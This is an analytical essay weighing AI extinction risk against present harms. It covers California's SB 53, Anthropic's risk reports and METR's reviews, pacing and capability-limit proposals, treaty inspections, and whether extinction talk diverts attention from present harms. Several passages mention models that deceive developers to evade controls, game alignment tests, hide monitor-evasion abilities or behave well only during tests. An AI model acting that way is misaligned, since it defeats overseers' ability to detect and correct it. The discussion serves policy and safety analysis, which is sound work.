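People who disagree about extinction can support the same law. At $10 million a life, preventing 50 deaths is worth $500 million, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify considerable effort without counting future generations or assuming that superintelligence is possible. Courts can also determine whether an incident killed 50 people far more easily than whether a model endangered humanity's long-term potential.

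A low threshold also produces evidence sooner. If a model helped a novice make a pathogen that killed 60 people, the deaths would show that safeguards had failed, while there was still time to fix them. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are also the most likely routes to much larger disasters, so testing for smaller incidents also helps address those.

SB 53 requires the same paperwork from a developer whose model might kill 60 people as from one whose model might kill everyone. Its "single incident" requirement also excludes gradual disempowerment and most of Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks. The law exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which matters if AI could help a government entrench itself.

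The rules on reporting are weaker still for near misses. Under California's SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole the weights and did nothing with them for a year, the developer would not have to report the theft. One useful exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

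### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

Because SB 53 leaves so much to developers, their risk assessments matter more than the statutory definition. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to low for the models it had as of July 15.

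In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It expects the misalignment it knows about to do little harm, and it considers severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely". If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks monitoring and security would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version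 also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

Some made-up numbers show why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 40% chance that safeguards then fail, and a 1% chance that a model which gets past them is able to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is

$$2\% \times 40\% \times 1\% = 0.008\%$$

or 1 in 12,500. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause one, the risk rises to 0.4%, fifty times higher, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities therefore says little about the model after next.

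METR based this review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The weakness of commitments triggered by capabilities is that two careful groups can look at the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous report. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks as long as they publish a justification within 30 days.

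Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, thinks that much of the talk about auditing safety claims is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned during training to game such tests. On this view, an outside reviewer can add a second opinion and perhaps catch sloppy reasoning, but cannot certify that a model is safe.

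### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation, and needed time to protect the model's weights. No incident had prompted the decision.

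Amodei did not base the delay on an estimate of p(doom). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. He thinks the right choices could make the risk "very small". He wants to slow development enough for safety work to keep up, but he opposes stopping altogether because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

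The six-week delay will probably slow AI progress very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep improving training methods, and the eventual model benefits from what they learn.

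Even a small reduction in extinction risk would also justify a delay this short. Even if superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, its arriving two and a half days later would mean about 425,000 more deaths, and cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 19,000 would make up for them. Better protection against theft could plausibly reduce the risk by that much, so the three-day estimate is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile. It is better evidence against the claim that Anthropic has substantially slowed the race.

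Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects that continuing this practice as AI took over more of the company's research would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These waiting periods slow progress more than the pretraining delay does because they interrupt the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next.

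Amodei's other proposals include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. He would also let the government block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but expects bitter disputes over it, because no one can prove much about the risk.

### Limits on capability, and how to measure them

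The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep building AI while people stay in charge. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the central promise, that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future.

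They also argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment.

A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. If it gives the piece that actually comes next a probability $p$, its loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over a large sample, and

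$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity has stayed useful while many tests of ability have become too easy, and developers can calculate it before a model has learned to act on its own.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks.

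One problem with limiting models by their loss is that loss doesn't measure what they learn afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general capability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

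Developers could also easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies could also use the time to find better training methods.

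Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers than loss is, but harder to measure, since a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability. The evidence against using loss alone is strong, but a combination of measures gives companies more to argue about when a limit is near.

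Kaplan's charts included three models that Anthropic had not released, and the latest of these scored well above Anthropic's strongest public model. Limits that apply only at release would therefore come too late for any danger that begins inside the company.

### Bans, and when to lift them

Yudkowsky and Soares think none of this is close to enough. Under the treaty they want, inspectors would monitor any large collection of AI chips. They suggest a limit as low as eight of the best 2024 chips, and want governments to destroy an illegal data centre if its owners refuse to close it. The case for going this far depends on their prediction that nobody would survive a superintelligence built with current methods.

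The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but on weaker premises than Yudkowsky and Soares use. It mentions extinction alongside the loss of jobs, freedom and control, so someone who doubts their argument can still sign it. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

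The AI Futures Project is in between. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

| Proposal | What stops | What has to happen before it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of one model | Anthropic judges that alignment and security are good enough |
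| OpenAI's limits | AI beyond an agreed level | Companies show that their safeguards are adequate for the next level |
| AI Futures Project | AI research and development | High confidence in how to build the dangerous systems safely, or a failed negotiation |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
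| Yudkowsky and Soares | Development of superintelligence, everywhere | A far better understanding of alignment, perhaps from people with enhanced intelligence |

The last three conditions could take decades to meet. Scientific consensus would be especially hard to reach, because scientists disagree about the risk by orders of magnitude and a ban would prevent them from studying the systems. Supporters can answer that the burden of proof should work this way when a mistake would be permanent. But the statement does not specify who would decide whether a consensus exists, so a government that wanted to end the ban early could declare that one does.

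### Rivals and inspections

All these plans have to account for competitors. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. If Amodei's estimates are right, any company or country that slowed down alone for that long would lose its lead. Lifland therefore criticises Amodei for saying so little about international agreement.

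Whether rivals can cooperate depends on what each fears. Suppose two governments both put the chance of disaster at 5% if they slow down together and 15% if they both race. A government that slows down alone faces a 20% chance, because its less careful rival would win, and one that races alone faces 10%. Each government should then do what it expects the other to do, and should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could give each government that confidence in its rival. They would not help if one government wanted to win so much that it would rather race alone than slow down together.

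Inspecting large training runs is feasible for now. Nvidia's H100, one of the leading chips of 2023, performs around $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training. A run of $10^{26}$ operations in three months needs about 32,000 of them, which draw as much power as a town and are hard to hide. A run of $10^{24}$ needs only about 320, which would fit in an ordinary building. McCandlish's disclosure therefore implies that a treaty would be harder to enforce, because the less computing power a leading model takes, the lower the limit has to be and the more buildings inspectors have to enter. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed, so the limit would have to keep falling.

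Agreements so far are much looser. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but does not limit research.

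### When catastrophe is a reason to race

Fear of catastrophe can speed up AI development as well as slow it down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. Someone who thinks an authoritarian lock-in would be an existential catastrophe can conclude that building it first is a safety measure. Companies can make the same argument about one another. Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company at the front could pull the rest of the industry towards better practices, but they admitted that being ahead also accelerates the field.

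This argument gives a developer some reason not to pause alone, but much less reason to reject a joint slowdown. Every competitor can use it, including those that the others consider careless. People also tend to keep using it after the facts that justified it have changed. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but the work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

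A company that says it must race for safety's sake could guard against this by stating in advance what would change its mind, such as a verified agreement with its rivals or proof that they are further behind than it thought. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it.

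## Whether concern with extinction crowds out present harms

Many people who study AI's effects on society think the debate about extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. For example, from 2013 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to help decide which parents to investigate for childcare benefit fraud, and a foreign nationality raised a parent's risk score. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, many of whom fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

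The complaint about distraction can mean at least four things:

- Moral: if future generations count, they outweigh everyone alive today, so cases like the Dutch one barely matter.
- Attention: the public and the press worry about a speculative disaster and overlook the people AI is hurting now.
- Resources: money and researchers go to superintelligence when they could have gone to present problems.
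- Political: AI companies talk about distant dangers to avoid rules on the products they sell today.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) makes all four complaints on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. Other critics focus on one or two. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, for example, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it leaves open whether the discussion makes people already harmed by AI worse off.

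### Future people against present ones

Loi and colleagues object to multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. Even if that probability is only 1%, the result is far larger than anything that affects only the present, so a government could dismiss a violation of someone's rights as too small to matter. They agree that future people count, but deny that human dignity is a quantity that a large enough number can outweigh.

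This is a fair criticism of at least the strong form of the argument from the size of the future. It does not affect the argument from people now alive, which gives future generations no weight. Respecting rights doesn't always mean putting present problems first. An AI system that killed everyone would violate the rights of 8 billion living people, and a company that knowingly ran that risk without asking them would arguably wrong them even if they all survived.

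Many rights can also be respected without cutting spending on AI safety. The Dutch authorities should have stopped treating nationality as a sign of fraud however much the country spent on AI safety, and stopping would have taken no resources from safety research. Work on extinction risk and work on present harms compete only where they need the same money, staff or legislative time.

Loi and colleagues also think longtermists overlook dangers that are hard to model. For example, rights violations can weaken democracies, which may then fail to cooperate against a larger threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misalignment, but concede that the bias they suspect in longtermists needs empirical study. Their point resembles Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, and a longtermist could accept it without changing any values.

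Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile P. Torres are more hostile. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, longtermism and effective altruism, which tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's summary of their paper, traces much of the drive to build human-level AI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the prejudices of eugenics survive in these movements, whose members build systems that harm marginalised groups while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

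Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments. The history is also weak evidence about the risk itself, since an early believer's ugly opinions don't make an AI system any less likely to hide its goals. It is more relevant to what a group might fail to notice. The TESCREAL label also covers both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to ban it. Torres thinks effective altruists and AI accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future, but the two groups recommend opposite policies.

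### What frightening headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

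Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, in points.

| What people rated | Scale | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
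| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

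The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the June study, a partial replication, found a slight rise. The June result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Participants in June also considered AI both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

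Judging by the experiments, frightening headlines probably don't make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments don't show what years of such coverage would do. They are also much weaker evidence about whether the press neglects these harms, because participants could worry about as many things as they liked, whereas a front page has limited space. If a story about superintelligence replaces one about a biased hiring tool, readers may never hear about the tool. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes that the result also leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

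Campaigners may have practical reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigns, so independent replication would be useful.

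### The 2026 midterm elections

American voters in 2026 were worried about extinction from AI, but candidates mostly talked about other issues. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

Few people planned to base their vote on these worries. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem, more than chose education.

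The campaigns connected AI to jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging guidance for almost half of the key battleground races, often to attack Republicans for supporting $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. Extinction came up occasionally, as in a Montana advertisement that showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause it.

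Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that voters then approved more than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centres. He thinks AI decided few votes outside such measures and some local races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits anxiety about AI and technology for the Democrats' victories. The polls fit Hashim's view better, although a small group that cares intensely can swing a close race.

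If either concern crowded out the other in this election, concern with present harms crowded out concern with extinction. Concern with present harms may also do more to slow AI down. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity. By comparison, forecasters expect Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. But companies can build data centres elsewhere, and a ban that voters want because of their electricity bills may end when the bills fall.

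This gives some support to the claim in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that concern about one danger tends to strengthen concern about others. Someone who distrusts AI companies because of chatbots may also be more willing to believe that they are careless about superintelligence. But the alliance between people with different concerns could break down when legislators have to choose what goes into a bill.

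### Where the money and staff go

Loi and colleagues support the complaint about resources by citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had directed to AI safety. The figure comes from a 2023 forum post and is out of date, since donors gave about $550 million in AI safety grants in 2025 alone. Nobody seems to have compiled a comparable total for work on present harms. One large pledge, made by ten American foundations in October 2025, commits $500 million over five years to projects on AI's effects on work, education, democracy and culture. It averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of the 2025 safety grants.

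Unequal funding does not show that money for AI safety was diverted from work on AI's present harms. Coefficient Giving also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so without AI safety its donors might have paid for more bednets rather than audits of hiring software. To show diversion, researchers would need to find donors who moved their funding from present harms to extinction risk, or who would otherwise have funded work on present harms.

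Research on present harms and research on extinction risk both receive very little funding compared with what the industry spends on data centres. Inside AI companies, people who work on biased outputs and people who work on hidden goals compete for resources mainly with those trying to make models more capable.

The clearest case of diversion is in the British government, which in February 2025 renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or free speech. This explicitly dropped some present harms but not all of them, since the same announcement created a team to work on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The change also came when many governments were turning against regulation that might hold back growth, so fear of extinction was probably not the only reason for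 it.

### Do warnings protect companies?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks talk of extinction helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. The institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that such talk makes flawed systems look all-powerful, which attracts investment and encourages a race with China, and that it reduces policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because it threatens no current product. They reason that the company keeps profiting unless AI escapes control, at which point profits would no longer matter.

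*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed caused the alarm. More investment does not necessarily reduce attention to present harms, and companies express plenty of concern in their own statements about immediate problems that could damage their brands. The claim about flawed systems is also less convincing now that AI agents can complete tasks that take skilled people many hours.

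The evidence from lobbying is mixed. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category while its chief executive was publicly calling for global regulation. This is the behaviour critics describe, but it does not show that the warnings made the lobbying more effective. The final Act also covers both present harms, such as discrimination in hiring, and systemic risk.

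Much of the industry fought laws that deal only with catastrophe, which companies should have welcomed if their warnings about catastrophe were mainly a way to deflect attention from present harms. *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing super PACs, campaign groups that can spend without limit, to elect politicians who would block strict regulation. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* puts the largest of them, Leading the Future, at $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

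Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered on election night, while groups campaigning for AI safety did well. These groups have industry money too. Anthropic, which benefits if voters see it as the responsible company, gave $20 million to one of them. The political complaint therefore fits some conduct, especially the voluntary promises that companies offer in place of law. It does not explain well why legislators write laws about catastrophic risk, because most of the industry's campaign money went to the other side.

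Legislators' priorities don't suggest that concern with extinction has crowded out present harms. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 29 European policymakers, academics and other experts. Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% of those who answered were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. Several said they worried more about these nearer risks than about extinction. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) groups the inquiries that US lawmakers have promised under headings such as data centres, surveillance, chips, and the White House's ties to industry.

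Congress has also paid attention to loss of control. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill in September, prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Recent cyber incidents had added to fears that developers might lose control of their models. An attack that has already happened is both a present harm and a warning, which may be why concerns about present harms and extinction are easiest to combine in cybersecurity.

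### Where the two concerns agree and conflict

| Policy | For present harms | For catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which products hurt people | Reveals near misses |
| Independent audits | Find discrimination and unsafe advice | Give a second opinion on dangerous abilities |
| Liability | Compensates victims | Makes carelessness expensive |
| Security | Protects customers' data | Makes models harder to steal |
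| A pause | Slows job losses, but delays medical advances | Gives safety research time |
| Publishing model weights | Lets outsiders check a model and compete with its maker | Makes a dangerous model impossible to recall |
| Specialist regulators | Can investigate complaints | Can test new models, if they have time |

The first four serve both concerns only if legislators design them to. A system that reports only incidents with more than 50 casualties would miss a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to kill himself and a hiring tool that unfairly rejected 10,000 people. Ordinary liability misses the largest disasters instead, because no court could make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupted it or left nobody to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed higher damages for small accidents that could easily have been enormous, so that companies pay for the larger risk before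 a disaster makes that impossible.

Concern with extinction and concern with present harms conflict more sharply over secrecy. Auditors who look for bias want to publish how a model behaves and let others repeat their tests, while someone who finds that a model can help design a pathogen has good reason to keep the details private. Regulators can partly solve this by publishing results about discrimination in full and sharing the dangerous details only with vetted people. They cannot compromise in the same way over a model's weights, because once the weights are public, unvetted people can download them too.

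The conflict over staff is easier to quantify. Suppose a regulator has 50 engineers who can examine an AI system in detail, and all of them investigate complaints about lending, hiring and chatbots. Each prevents about $5 million of harm a year. Moving ten of them to test new frontier models would allow about $50 million more of this harm each year.

On the earlier calculation, the lives of all Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the move is worthwhile if it cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by

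$$\frac{\$50\ \text{million}}{\$3{,}400\ \text{trillion}} \approx \frac{1}{68\ \text{million}}$$

If the risk is 1%, ten engineers have to remove only about one part in 680,000 of it. On these numbers, the director should move them, and probably most of the other 40 as well. Loi and colleagues fear this outcome, and it follows here even without counting future people. The stakes are so large that almost any assumed effect on extinction outweighs a benefit that the regulator can measure.

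But the director cannot tell whether ten testers would reduce the risk by one in 68 million or not at all. A company might ignore their findings, or a model might behave well only during tests. The first few testers are also likely to achieve more than the fortieth, which is a reason to move some engineers but not all. People harmed by a lending algorithm may have a legal right to an investigation, even if the staff could do more good elsewhere.

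Hiring ten more people would be better. At $300,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, far less than the $50 million of harm that moving the existing staff would allow. Where legislators control the budget, they have mostly created the choice between helping victims of discrimination and protecting people from extinction. A regulator does have to choose when qualified people are scarce because AI companies can pay them several times as much. It could then guarantee each job a minimum number of engineers and move the rest as evidence comes in. It could also give lawyers and social scientists more of the discrimination cases, since many of those cases don't require someone who can test a frontier model.

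### Whose view of the future?

Even people who accept the arithmetic may dislike who is doing it. In the effective altruism movement's own survey in 2020, 76% of respondents were white, 71% were men, and most were under 35. Some of the movement's members advise governments. Loi and colleagues note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a technology adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. One adviser is weak evidence of control, since Heinrich has other staff and his own opinions. But the wider concern about donors' influence is reasonable, because a few donors can pay for much of the expertise available to legislators who have little of their own.

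Proponents can answer that an argument is no worse for coming from an unusual group, and that early warnings often come from such groups. They can also point to the polls. If most Americans fear for human survival and want AI to go more slowly, a law that slows it does not impose a minority's values on everyone else. The people who make these decisions now run a handful of AI companies, and they are even less representative of the public.

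This is a good defence of policies to prevent extinction, but it doesn't justify everything longtermists want. A mother who tells a pollster that she worries about human survival is probably thinking of her children, not $10^{24}$ future lives. She has not agreed to fill the galaxy with digital minds, or to accept a strong world government because it would make a long future more likely. Public fear gives governments a mandate to keep people alive and in charge, but it doesn't entitle anyone to decide what humanity should eventually become.

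Specialists also deserve more deference on some questions than on others. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests who disagreed about extinction differed mainly over forecasts and causes, where technical knowledge helps. Arguments about AI companions depended more on values and definitions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cited evidence that such products reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's stated views were compatible with her measurements, but he disagreed with her about whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that people want. AI researchers have no more authority than anyone else to settle that question.

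Governments could ask citizens directly, for example by giving a randomly chosen panel time to question experts and recommend what risks to accept. Ojanen and colleagues found that European experts considered more citizen participation desirable but unlikely. Panels would be slow, and members might defer to whichever experts the organisers invited. Panels would be most useful for choices that the polls leave open, such as how long a delay in medical progress people would accept for a given reduction in risk. No existing institution could carry out Häggström's proposed test, which is the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.
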